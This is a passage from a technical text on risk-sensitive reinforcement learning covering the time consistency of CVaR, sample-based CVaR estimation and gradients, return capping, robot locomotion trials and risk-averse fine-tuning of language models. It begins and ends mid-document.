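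CVaR improved by only about 3% over the policy with the best average, and without the true optimum we cannot tell how much more it could have improved. In the earlier two-step example, exponential utility produces only the policies that ignore the first cost, so the search would stop at a CVaR of 12.33 and miss the optimum of 11.17.

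## Whether a plan must survive reconsideration

A criterion is time consistent if the plan that is best at the start remains best whenever someone reconsiders it by the same criterion. Suppose an operator stops halfway through a storm and recalculates the best plan for the rest of it. The original plan is still optimal if the criterion is the average cost, a nested risk measure or undiscounted exponential utility, but a different action may look better if the criterion is the CVaR of the total cost.

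Researchers disagree about whether a safety criterion needs this property. Boda and Filar (2006), in *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, give an example in which CVaR lacks it, and they recommend a different measure for investments over several periods. Defenders of CVaR can answer that it measures the risk of the whole storm, so an operator who cares about that risk has no reason to recalculate it halfway through.

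### The same gamble before and during a storm

Suppose a storm fades with probability 0.5 and costs nothing. Otherwise it intensifies, and the operator either releases some water, which always costs 5, or holds it back, which costs 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. The conditional value-at-risk level is α = 50%.

| Action if the storm intensifies | CVaR before the storm | CVaR once it intensifies | Mean once it intensifies |
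|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold back | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Before the storm, the best plan is to hold the water back. Once the storm intensifies, the same criterion favours the release.

Half of all storms intensify, and none of these costs less than a storm that fades. Before the storm, they therefore make up the entire worst half of cases, and the CVaR is their mean cost. Once the storm has intensified, the worst half contains only the costlier half of these storms. If the operator holds the water back, four fifths of that half cost 10, which gives a CVaR of 8.

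*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) cites a portfolio problem in which applying a risk measure to the total makes a risk-averse investor act as if risk-neutral at intermediate stages. The storm example has the same structure.

Reconsideration can also lead an operator to take more risk. In the earlier example with a first cost of 0 or 10 and α = 60%, the best plan is to accept a certain cost of 5 if the first cost is 0. An operator who recalculated at that point would choose the gamble instead, because its CVaR is 4. This would raise the CVaR of the total cost, as seen from the start, from 11.17 to 12.33.

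Variance penalties have the same problem. Under Mannor and Tsitsiklis's zero-variance policy, an agent that has already received 1 turns down a second reward of 1. If the agent reconsidered at that point, it would accept the reward, because a guaranteed amount adds no variance.

### What the definitions require

Yu and Shen use a definition that Ruszczyński proposed in 2010. Write ρ_k for the risk as assessed at step k, and take two sequences of costs, Z and W, that are identical from step l to step k − 1. The measure is time consistent if

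ρ_k(Z) ≤ ρ_k(W) in every state at step k implies ρ_l(Z) ≤ ρ_l(W).

In the storm example, releasing and holding back both have a CVaR of 0 if the storm fades. If it intensifies, the CVaR is 5 for releasing and 8 for holding back. Releasing is therefore at least as good in both later states, so consistency would require it to be at least as good before the storm. But at that point its CVaR is 5, compared with 4 for holding back.

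Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, use an equation instead. In terms of costs, it is ρ_0(Z) = ρ_0(ρ_t(Z)), so replacing the uncertain future cost with its risk at the later time t must leave today's risk unchanged. For the plan to hold back, the later risk is 0 or 8 with equal probability. The CVaR of this later risk is 8, but the CVaR of the plan itself is 4, so the equation does not hold. They credit Artzner and colleagues, among others, with explicit examples in which VaR and CVaR fail this test.

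*Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016) defines consistency for plans instead of measures. It calls an optimal policy time consistent if, at each later stage, the rest of the policy is optimal for the problem that remains. A plan can pass this test even if the measure fails the general one. If the release cost 3 instead of 5, it would have the lower CVaR both before the storm (3 against 4) and during it (3 against 8), so there would be no reason to change the plan.

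*On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (Shapiro, 2008) requires that the best decision in a state not depend on states that can no longer happen. CVaR fails this requirement too. Suppose that a storm that fades costs 7 instead of 0. The CVaR before the storm is then 7 with the release and 8.2 without it, so the best plan is to release. The operator's choice in an intensified storm therefore depends partly on what the storm would have cost if it had faded.

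Some inconsistencies are less serious. CVaR can ignore costs below the threshold, so a plan that includes a pointless cost can be optimal at the start but not when the operator reaches the point of incurring it, as in an example from Bäuerle and Ott. Breaking ties in favour of the lower mean removes this kind of inconsistency, but it doesn't help in the storm example because the plans there aren't tied.

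### The certified plan and the plan that runs

Consistency matters in practice because, without it, an agent that replans will not carry out the plan that someone approved. Suppose a regulator caps the CVaR at 4.5, and the engineers submit the plan to hold the water back, which has a CVaR of 4. If the controller recalculates the CVaR every five minutes, it will release the water whenever a storm intensifies. The system as run therefore has a CVaR of 5, which breaches the cap. Engineers often have controllers replan because new measurements help correct errors in the model.

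The operator can now also make an early release before knowing whether the storm will intensify, at a cost of 4.5 either way. The table compares four ways of deciding, all at α = 50%.

| Operator | Decisions | CVaR of the total | Mean | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the plan with the lowest CVaR | Waits, then holds back | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Recalculates CVaR during the storm | Waits, then releases | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
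| Recalculates, but anticipates doing so | Releases early | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Minimises nested CVaR | Releases early | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The operator in the second row rejects the early release because waiting seems to offer a CVaR of 4. The operator later abandons that plan and ends up with a CVaR of 5, which is higher than that of the early release. *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models* argues against inconsistent models because they lead to suboptimal policies. That is true of the second row but not of the first, which has the lowest CVaR of all. Even the second row has a much lower mean than an early release.

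The operator in the third row knows that a later recalculation will favour the release, so waiting really has a CVaR of 5, and the early release is better. Bäuerle and Ott mention work by Björk and Murgoci that similarly uses game theory to define consistent controls. The operator will carry out the resulting plan, but its CVaR is 0.5 higher than with commitment.

Nested CVaR leads to the same decision here, but not always. Suppose the later release costs 9 instead of 5. Once the storm intensifies, holding back is better (8 against 9), so an operator who recalculates will keep to the plan, and waiting has a CVaR of 4. The first three operators all wait. Waiting has a nested CVaR of 8, however, so the nested criterion still selects the early release. This raises the CVaR by 0.5 and the mean by 2.5, even though the operator would not have abandoned the plan.

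*Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models* acknowledges that practitioners choose simpler criteria over nested measures, even time-inconsistent ones, because the recursive objective has no clear interpretation. The paper offers an economic interpretation of that objective to persuade them to use nested measures.

### Keeping to the plan

The simplest reply to the case for consistency is to commit to the plan. A pump controller that looks up its actions in a fixed table never reconsiders them, so the city gets the CVaR that the engineers calculated, provided that the model is right. If the table includes the accumulated cost or the remaining allowance, recalculating it on the enlarged state gives the same actions. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz say that using policies derived from such equations naturally avoids time inconsistency.

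Committing to a plan is harder when people can override the controller or when the forecast changes. Someone then has to calculate a new plan and decide which criterion to use. Bäuerle and Ott suggest fixing the threshold s instead of the level α. Each cost then changes the threshold just as it changes the remaining allowance in their algorithm, and the rest of the original plan stays optimal for the new threshold.

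In the storm example, the best threshold before the storm is s = 0, and it is still 0 when the storm intensifies because nothing has been spilled by then. The expected overshoot is 4 for holding back and 5 for releasing, so holding back is still the better choice, as in the original plan. To express this choice as a CVaR, the operator would have to raise the level from 50% to anything above 80%.

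The operator can still respond to news. If a new forecast raises the chance of a spill of 10 from 40% to 55%, holding back has an expected overshoot of 5.5, and the release becomes the better choice. Bäuerle and Ott describe fixing the threshold s as an approximation, since the value of s that matches a given α depends on the model, and a new forecast can change that value.

Boda and Filar's target-percentile measure also fixes a threshold in advance. It uses the probability of missing a target, and today's probability is the average of the probabilities in the states that might come next. Lowering the probability in each of those states therefore lowers it today. The same is true of the expected value of any fixed function of the total cost, as long as the operator takes past costs into account.

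An updated threshold makes the operator's decisions consistent, but it doesn't make them cautious at every moment. During an intensified storm, the operator accepts a 40% chance of spilling 10 to save 1 on average. The justification is that the storm could have faded, but that doesn't protect the people downstream once it has intensified. This is acceptable if the safety requirement covers all storms together. But if the requirement is to protect whoever is exposed in each situation, committing to the plan with the lowest CVaR of the total doesn't meet it.

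### Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem

A designer might hope for a measure that is consistent, as cautious as CVaR and as easy to read from the distribution of the total. Kupper and Schachermayer prove that there is very little choice. Their theorem assumes that the measure

- depends only on the distribution of the total cost,
- is time consistent,
- satisfies monotonicity and translation equivariance, and assigns zero risk to a cost of zero,
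- assigns a positive risk to any positive cost that has a positive probability, however small (they call this "relevant").

Only exponential utility and its limits, the mean and the worst case, meet these conditions. A negative γ is also possible, but it describes someone who likes risk. Of these measures, only the mean and the worst case are coherent, so a designer who also wants coherence has no setting between them.

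CVaR meets every condition except consistency, and so does the mean plus upper semideviation with a weight between 0 and 1. VaR also fails the last condition, because at the 10% level it assigns no risk to a cost that occurs 5% of the time.

Consistency is restrictive because, under the theorem's conditions, it requires the risks of independent costs to add up exactly. When two independent costs arise, one at each of two steps, the second has the same distribution whatever happens at the first step, so its later risk is a fixed number. By translation equivariance, that number adds to the risk of the first cost. CVaR violates this requirement because good luck at one step can offset bad luck at another, which is why the ten small risks discussed earlier have a much lower CVaR together than the sum of their separate CVaRs.

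The proof of the theorem starts from a coin toss that raises or lowers the cost by a small amount ε. If η is the risk of this toss, subtracting η from both outcomes leaves a toss with zero risk. Exponential utility gives the same η for one value of γ. By consistency, repeating the adjusted toss adds no risk, even if a rule decides when to stop, as long as the rule has a time limit.

Kupper and Schachermayer then approximate any bounded random cost by a long series of such tosses. To imitate holding the water back, for example, they start the series between 0 and 10, at the point from which it stops near 10 in 40% of cases and near 0 in the rest. Since the tosses add no risk, the risk of holding back equals the starting point. This is 4, the mean, if η is zero. A positive η makes the series drift downwards, so it has to start higher, at about 5.23 when γ = 0.1. The measure's response to tiny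 tosses thus determines its value for every other cost, and exponential utility with the matching γ gives the same values.

In the storm example, the release is better under exponential utility if γ is above about 0.081, and holding back is better if γ is lower, both before the storm and during it. At γ = 0.1, the values before the storm are 2.81 for releasing and 2.95 for holding back. Once the storm intensifies, they are 5 for releasing and 5.23 for holding back.

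Kupper and Schachermayer relate their result to the independence axiom of decision theory, which says that mixing each of two options with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change which option is better. In the storm example, giving both releasing and holding back an even chance of a cost of 0 reverses their order under CVaR. Kupper and Schachermayer note that Machina and others showed that violating the axiom leads to inconsistent choices over time, at least if people don't update their preferences adequately. Updating the threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott do, could therefore still avoid the inconsistency.

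### What to give up

Anyone who rejects the exponential family must drop at least one of the theorem's conditions. Dropping translation equivariance gives the widest choice among measures that still depend only on the distribution. Kupper and Schachermayer prove that, under some technical conditions, the consistent measures are then those of the form u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]) for any continuous, strictly increasing function u. For totals that are never negative, a city could choose u(Z) = Z², so that a spill twice as large counts as four times the harm. During the intensified storm, the value is then 6.32 for holding back and 5 for releasing. Before the storm, it is 4.47 for holding back and 3.54 for releasing, so the ranking is the same. Without translation equivariance, however, the operator has to keep track of the cost so far, and adding a known charge to every storm can change the best plan.

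A designer can instead drop the condition that only the distribution matters. *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time* (Cheridito and Kupper, 2010) proves that every consistent measure that is monotone and translation-equivariant is a composition of one-step measures, which is the nested form. The value then depends on when information arrives. Suppose the operator has already decided to hold the water back, so the total is 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If the outcome is revealed all at once, nested CVaR at 50% is 4. If a forecast first reveals whether the storm will intensify, nested CVaR is 8, although the forecast changes neither the action nor the total.

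Yu and Shen study a milder consistent alternative, the expected conditional risk measure. It applies a one-step measure such as CVaR to each step's cost, as seen from the step before, then averages these risks over all possible histories and adds them up. Averaging between steps stops the caution from compounding. For the earlier process that continues with probability 0.2 after each step, nested CVaR at 10% is infinite, while this measure gives 2.25 without discounting.

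Yu and Shen prove that their measure is time consistent for discounted problems, but an operator who restarts the calculation can still reach a different decision. Suppose the release costs 5 at once and the result of holding back arrives one interval later. Before the storm, the undiscounted measure at α = 50% gives 5 for releasing and 4 for holding back. Restarting the calculation during the intensified storm gives 5 and 8, which reverses the choice, as under CVaR. This happens because the formula sets the CVaR threshold for each step one step earlier. To keep to the plan, the operator must carry that threshold forward, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method.

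The remaining option is to require only that a total sure to be acceptable later is acceptable now, and that the same holds for unacceptability. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a proof by Weber that, for convex measures that depend only on the distribution, a version of this weaker requirement leads to shortfall risk measures. The value of a shortfall risk measure is the smallest amount m for which the expected harm E[ℓ(Z − m)] is at most a fixed limit, where ℓ is some increasing harm function.

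CVaR fails even the weaker requirement. Suppose a storm that fades costs 8, and the operator holds the water back if the storm intensifies. The CVaR at 50% will then be 8 whether the storm fades or intensifies, but before the storm it is 8.8. A regulator with a cap of 8.5 would reject this plan, despite knowing that the plan will meet the cap once the next forecast arrives, whatever that forecast is.

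## Learning about rare costs from samples

Exact methods for minimising CVaR need a model of the process, but often a designer has only a set of runs from a simulator or the real system, and nothing unusual happens in most of them. At α = 1%, only ten of a thousand simulated storms fall in the worst fraction, and the CVaR estimate depends on those ten.

The estimator is simple. Sort the N total costs and average the αN highest. Replacing the expectation in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a sample average gives the same number:

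min over s of { s + (1/(αN)) Σ max{Z_i − s, 0} }.

Write m and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the excess over the VaR, among the worst fraction α of costs. If the distribution has no jump at the VaR and N is large, the typical error of the estimate is about

√( (σ² + (1 − α)m²) / (αN) ).

The error therefore depends on αN, the number of runs in the tail. If σ equals m, as it does when the excess is exponentially distributed, the typical error with a thousand runs is 14% of m at α = 10% and 45% of m at α = 1%. Reducing the error at α = 1% to 14% of m takes about ten thousand runs.

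The estimate also tends to be too low, because the formula uses the s that best suits the sample. Comparing many policies and keeping the one with the lowest estimate makes this bias worse, so the chosen policy needs to be evaluated on a fresh set of runs.

Heavy tails slow learning further. Suppose the probability that the cost exceeds z falls like 1/z^1.5. Then the CVaR is finite, but σ is infinite, so the error formula no longer applies. The error shrinks like N^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many runs instead of four. If the probability falls like 1/z, the CVaR is infinite, although every sample gives a finite estimate.

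An upper limit on the cost doesn't remove the problem in practice. Suppose one storm in 5,000 costs 10,010 and the rest cost 10. The CVaR at 1% is 210. In a sample of a thousand runs, there is an 82% chance that the bad storm never occurs, which gives an estimate of 10. If it occurs once, the estimate is 1,010. The estimator is right on average, but no estimate is close to 210.

### The gradient of CVaR

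A policy gradient method, like the one described earlier for the semideviation, can also lower CVaR. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient for CVaR. Write v for the VaR and, as before, ω for the summed gradients of the log-probabilities of a run's actions. The gradient is

E[max{Z − v, 0} ω]/α.

They obtained it by differentiating an integral whose limits move with the policy, but there is a shorter route. CVaR equals v + E[max{Z − v, 0}]/α, and v minimises this expression, so a small change in v has no first-order effect. Only the changes in the probabilities of the runs matter, and ω measures those. The algorithm has four steps:

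1. Run the current policy N times and record Z and ω for each run.
2. Sort the costs and take the αN-th highest as the estimate of v.
3. For every run that costs more than v, multiply ω by the excess Z − v.
4. Add up the results, divide by αN, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because they don't depend on the policy's parameters. But at α = 1%, a thousand runs give only nine useful terms, because the tenth-worst run sets v and so has no excess.

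Subtracting v is essential because making one bad run more likely pushes another out of the worst fraction, so the damage depends on how much worse the first run is than the mildest run in the tail. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary gradient to the worst runs without subtracting v can give an arbitrarily large error. With the subtraction, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They also prove that the method converges to a local optimum if total rewards are bounded and continuous, some smoothness conditions hold, and the batches slowly grow.

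The method was tested on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. At α = 5%, the policy trained for CVaR had a better CVaR but a lower average score than one trained to maximise the average. The CVaR policy avoided deep gaps in the stack, which can earn many points but can also end the game. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) used the same gradient formula to optimise the average subject to a limit on CVaR.

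### Blindness to success

The CVaR gradient uses only the worst fraction α of runs, so at α = 5% it discards 95% of the data. An agent trained this way may also never learn from the runs that went well. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it with a maze.

A simulated agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point for each step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard charges a random fee 20% of the time, averaging 32 points when charged. The short route has the better average score, but a longer route around the zone has the better CVaR at 5%.

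During training with the CVaR gradient, the agent took the long route in up to half the runs of a batch, but none of these runs was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent spent all of the worst runs wandering without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and lost exactly 32 points in each. No loss in the tail exceeded the value-at-risk, so the gradient was zero and the policy stopped changing.

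Greenberg and colleagues prove that bigger batches make it harder to escape. If a fraction β of runs share the same worst result, with β above α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most n exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the number of runs per batch. With N = 400, α = 5% and β = 25%, this probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

Their remedy starts training with the average over all runs and gradually lowers the risk level to α, so that the agent learns from successful runs too. Meanwhile, a sampler finds which conditions led to the worst runs and draws similar ones more often. Each run gets a weight that corrects for this oversampling. If a dangerous condition occurs once in a thousand real runs but once in ten training runs, its weight is 1/100. Sampling exactly from the worst fraction would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of α,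 which makes up for the discarded runs.

In the maze, the agent needed both the sampler and the gradual risk level to find the long route. With the sampler alone, it still failed to learn from its successes, and with the gradual risk level alone, it learned the short route.

In a driving simulation, the agent had to follow a car that braked hard in about 4% of drives. At α = 1%, the method lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with training on the average cost. Training with the plain CVaR gradient gave a worse CVaR than training on the average cost, so a poor method of optimising a tail criterion can produce worse tail costs than optimising the average.

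The sampler needs control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real river. Greenberg and colleagues also keep the weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. A condition that should have a weight of 1/100 would then get 1/5, which is 20 times too large and makes training more cautious than α implies.

### Keeping the good runs

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every run but caps its return at a threshold. In terms of costs, this means counting any total below a threshold C as C and minimising E[max{Z, C}]. This expectation equals C plus the expected overshoot above C, so minimising it is the same as the inner problem in Bäuerle and Ott's exact method. Mead and colleagues prove that the solution also minimises CVaR if C is the VaR of the best policy.

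Keeping the low-cost runs adds less information than it seems to. Each contributes Cω to the gradient instead of nothing, but ω averages to zero over all runs, so the extra terms cancel on average. If C equals the current policy's VaR, capping and discarding therefore move the policy in the same direction on average.

The benefit must come from lower noise and from the choice of the threshold C. Capping reduces noise because it lets a standard algorithm compare every run with a learned prediction of its cost. The method also moves C towards the current policy's VaR after each update but keeps it at or below a limit, such as the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. While the current policy is poor, this limit keeps C below the policy's VaR, so more than a fraction α of runs can affect training.

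Mead and colleagues compared capping with the original CVaR gradient and with a version built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. They made the maze harder by penalising every step, and trained agents with each method from six random starts. All six capped agents found the long route. Of the six PPO agents, two found the long route, one learned the short route and three never learned to reach the target. None of the agents trained with the original gradient learned to reach the target.

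Capping made less difference in a road navigation task, where the PPO version did about as well in six of eight training runs but never learned to reach the destination in the other two. The main comparison leaves out those two runs, so it overstates how well the PPO version performed.

The limit on C also has to be chosen carefully. In the maze, agents settled on the short route when the limit was set to the best policy's actual VaR, which is the ideal value in theory. In a simulated moon landing, a limit based on doing nothing didn't work consistently. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of a policy trained to optimize the average, and training that policy took 400,000 extra steps.

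### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of future costs from each state, often as a list of quantiles. Every run helps train this estimate, and the agent computes the CVaR by averaging the highest quantiles.

The method's main advantage is that it can combine parts of different runs. Consider the earlier process of ten independent steps, each costing 1 with probability 0.1. A hundred runs will almost certainly not include a total of 10, but they contain a thousand steps, which is enough to estimate the probability at each step and calculate the distribution of the total. Combining runs doesn't help when one rare event causes the whole cost, because the agent still has to observe that event.

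Choosing actions from the distribution is also difficult. An agent that always picks the action with the lowest CVaR of the remaining cost replans at each step, so it may not minimise the CVaR of the total cost. Mead and colleagues note that most distributional methods target a CVaR recalculated at each step, and that a version adapted to the total cost performed poorly against policy gradients in a later comparison. Greenberg and colleagues report that distributional methods also suffer from blindness to success.

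### How many runs theory requires

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study an MDP with S states and A actions, scaled so that every total lies between 0 and 1. They bound the regret over K runs, here measured in CVaR. In the hardest problems, no algorithm can have a regret below the order of

√(SAK/α).

Reaching an average regret of ε therefore takes on the order of SA/(αε²) runs, ten times as many at α = 1% as at 10%. For an MDP the size of the two-tank model, with 3,976 states and three actions, this is about 120 million storms at α = 1% and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

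The factor 1/α comes from the dual form of CVaR. The adversary's factors average to 1 and never exceed 1/α, so their average square is at most 1/α. Errors in the estimate therefore grow by a factor of at most about √(1/α).

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the total cost has a suitably continuous distribution. Without that assumption, their guarantee is √(SAK)/α, which would require a hundred times as many runs at α = 1% as at 10%. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes the assumption from the leading term, so distributions with jumps, such as Gamble's, no longer have a worse rate. Its smaller terms still grow like 1/α. The paper also requires K to be at least on the order of S³AH²/α, where H is the number of steps. For the tanks this is more than 10^16 storms, so the result shows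 how difficulty changes with α but does not give a usable sample size.

### Variance needs two runs

Variance contains the square of the mean, and squaring the cost of one run gives E[Z²] on average instead of (E[Z])². The product of the costs of two independent runs does average (E[Z])². Luo and colleagues give an equivalent formula, which they credit to the statistician Corrado Gini:

Var(Z) = ½ E[(Z − Z*)²],

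where Z* is the cost of an independent run. CVaR needs no such pair once s is fixed.

A second run is easy to get if the whole process can restart. A method that learns after every step would need to sample the next state twice from the same state and action. Like the mini-batch measures, this requires a simulator.

A variance estimate uses every run, but rare costs can still dominate it. In twenty runs of Gamble, there is a 36% chance that the bad storm never occurs, and the estimated variance is then 0 instead of 42.75.

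### Four-legged robots on unfamiliar ground

The best recent evidence from physical machines comes from *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025). Zeng and Dixit trained four-legged robots in simulation to follow speed commands on flat ground. Training maximised the average reward subject to a lower limit on the CVaR of the reward, so good runs also contributed to learning. The limit followed the policy's own VaR as the policy improved, so training continued to target the worst runs but did not impose a fixed safety requirement.

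They trained policies at five levels of α from 5% to 75% and compared them with plain PPO, which was trained for the average alone. The simulated tests used eight conditions absent from training. With a drifting speed sensor or delayed commands, the policy for α = 5% had nearly twice the average and CVaR of plain PPO. Lower values of α also did better on rough terrain and when something pushed the robot. The policy for 25% was best with changed friction or outdated sensor readings, and plain PPO was best on a slope and with altered motor settings. The abstract's claim of nearly twice the performance in unseen environments therefore holds in two of the eight conditions.

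Zeng and Dixit then tested three policies on a real robot. For the grass trials, they hid soft cones under artificial turf and counted a trial as a success if the robot stayed on its feet for 80 seconds.

| Test on the real robot | α = 5% | α = 25% | Average only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp, success rate | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp, reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
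| Grass, success rate | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass, reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

Both risk-averse policies succeeded more often than plain PPO on unfamiliar ground. On flat ground, their average reward was lower than plain PPO's, by about 3% at α = 25% and 22% at α = 5%. More caution didn't always make the policy safer or more useful, since the α = 5% policy failed to climb the ramp in 30% of trials.

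Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and terrain, but success rates of 55%, 70% and 85% don't correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 15. They would fit 20 trials, but even then the gap on grass between 85% and 55% could be chance. Failures were also common, so the test shows that training on a tail criterion can make a robot more robust to new conditions, but not that it prevents failures that happen once in a thousand runs.

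Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose among the three policies while walking, using the rewards it collected. On the ramp it settled on the policy for 25% within two minutes. On grass it ruled out the policy for 5%, which had the highest success rate, because that policy earned less reward. They acknowledge that their selection rule does not account for risk. Selecting a policy by its average reward can undo the protection gained by training for the tail.

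### Rare harmful text

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a program learns from these comparisons to score responses, and training raises the model's average score. A limit on average harm can allow dangerous responses because safe ones offset them. For example, if ten very safe responses each score −1 for harm and one dangerous response scores 10, the average is zero.

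*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average with a risk measure to make toxic responses rarer. Training starts with all the data and later focuses on the worst responses, as Greenberg and colleagues recommend. The paper reports that the resulting models are more cautious with negative or toxic prompts and perform better over all prompts than models trained with ordinary RLHF. If that holds up, the extra caution does not reduce average performance, unlike the robot's caution on flat ground.

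*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026) addresses the choice of α. Earlier risk-averse methods fix the level of caution during training, but the new method lets an operator adjust it when the model is in use. The same model could then be more cautious about medical advice than about film reviews.

Testing such claims takes a lot of fresh data. If a model produces a dangerous response once in 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. A lower average toxicity score on a small test set is therefore weak evidence about severe and rare outputs. The tail also depends on the program that scores the responses. If that program rates a dangerous response as harmless, the response never enters the worst fraction, and CVaR training does not discourage it.

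### Corrupted human feedback

The comparisons themselves can be mistaken or manipulated. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, a September 2026 paper, study an agent that optimises the CVaR of the total reward but learns about rewards only from comparisons. After each run, the agent receives one answer to whether the run was better than a fixed reference run. An adversary can reverse up to C of the K answers. With known transition probabilities, the main terms of the regret bound are

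(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is a lower bound on how strongly the answers respond to differences in reward. When α falls from 10% to 1%, the first term grows about threefold and the corruption term grows tenfold.

A small example adapted from the paper, which concerns errors in transition probabilities, helps explain the difference. A process costs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is at most α. Its CVaR is p/α, so an error of ε in p changes the CVaR by ε/α. Random sampling errors are smaller for rarer events, but an adversary's errors don't shrink in this way. After K runs, the typical sampling error in p is about √(p/K), which is at most √(α/K), so the typical error in the CVaR is at most about 1/√(αK).

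Ni and Lai's algorithm limits the effect of false answers by giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, where one could change the reward estimate most. It sets each weight before it receives the answer.

They tested it on a synthetic problem with two steps, nine possible controllers and α = 20%. Over 6,000 runs with 20 reversed answers, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a robust algorithm without the weights. When the agent also had to learn the transition probabilities, average regret was about 3,600 with the weights and 6,000 without them.

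An algorithm that ignored the corruption sometimes had lower regret than either robust method. But with known transition probabilities and 80 reversed answers, its range of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in all ten trials. Both robust methods' ranges contained the true reward in every trial, so their advantage over the simpler algorithm was a valid estimate of uncertainty, though they did not always produce a better policy.

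## Matching the criterion to the safety requirement

An accurate estimate is of little use if the criterion doesn't measure what the safety requirement is about. A requirement usually starts as a sentence that a regulator or an operator could write, and each criterion corresponds to a different sentence.

| Safety requirement | Criterion that expresses it |
|---|---|
| Output should be uniform, with too little as bad as too much | Variance of the total |
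| Costs should not run far over the average that the budget assumes | Upper semideviation of the total |
| At most one storm in ten may spill more than a fixed amount | VaR of the total |
| The worst tenth of storms may spill no more than a fixed amount on average | CVaR of the total |
| The average total should stay acceptable even if the model is wrong at every step | Nested CVaR |
| Each extra unit spilled multiplies the harm by the same factor | Exponential utility |

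### Total, peak or typical step

Every row of the table concerns a total, but the total isn't always what does the damage. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, use the highest cost at any step instead:

Y = max{ c(x_0, u_0), c(x_1, u_1), …, c_N(x_N) }.

Conditional value-at-risk of the peak is recommended when the size of a brief violation matters more than its accumulation. In a stormwater system, the peak water level indicates how far a flood will spread and how fast water will leave through an open outlet, and therefore how large the pipes downstream must be. Pipes that could carry the worst possible peak may cost too much, so designers could instead plan for the average peak in the worst fraction α of cases.

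Controllers can rank in opposite orders by total spill and by peak spill. Suppose one controller spills 1 unit in each of twelve intervals and another spills 6 units in a single interval. The second is better for a river that accumulates pollution because its total is lower (6 against 12), but the first is better for a street that floods only when the water is high because its peak is lower (1 against 6).

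Minimising the CVaR of the peak takes only a small change to Bäuerle and Ott's method. The state carries the highest cost so far, z, instead of the remaining allowance. For a fixed threshold s, the final charge is the amount by which the peak exceeds s, and for every earlier step

J_t(x, z) = min over u of E[ J_{t+1}(next state, max{c(x, u), z}) | x, u ].

Chapman, Fauß and Smith solve this recursion for each s and then choose the best s. A single table would also be enough for every s. Because max{Y − s, 0} equals max{Y, s} − s, the computer can minimise the average of max{Y, s} by starting z at s.

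The peak, too, leaves out some spills. Once a storm has caused a spill of 6, later spills of up to 6 don't raise Y, so the controller has no reason to prevent them. A designer who also cares about those spills has to break ties by the total or limit both the peak and the total.

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the cost of any given hour or day. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. They recommend this criterion for keeping costly periods rare and mild, and test it on machine replacement and energy storage.

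An agent can learn this criterion from one run, without restarting the process. It keeps an estimate of the VaR, raises the estimate by a small step times 1 − α after a cost above it, and lowers it by the same step times α otherwise. For a fixed policy, the estimate settles where a fraction α of costs exceed it. The policy changes more slowly than the estimate, and is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum only if it comes close enough to one late in training.

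Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that long-run CVaR can't distinguish isolated bad periods from clustered ones. Suppose two pumping stations each spill 10 units in 5% of hours and nothing otherwise. The bad hours are independent of each other at the first station and come in blocks of twenty at the second. Both stations have a long-run CVaR of 10 at the 5% level, but the second regularly spills 200 units into the river within a day, and the first almost never does. The criterion therefore suits harm that disappears before the next period, but not harm that builds up.

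### Safe starting conditions

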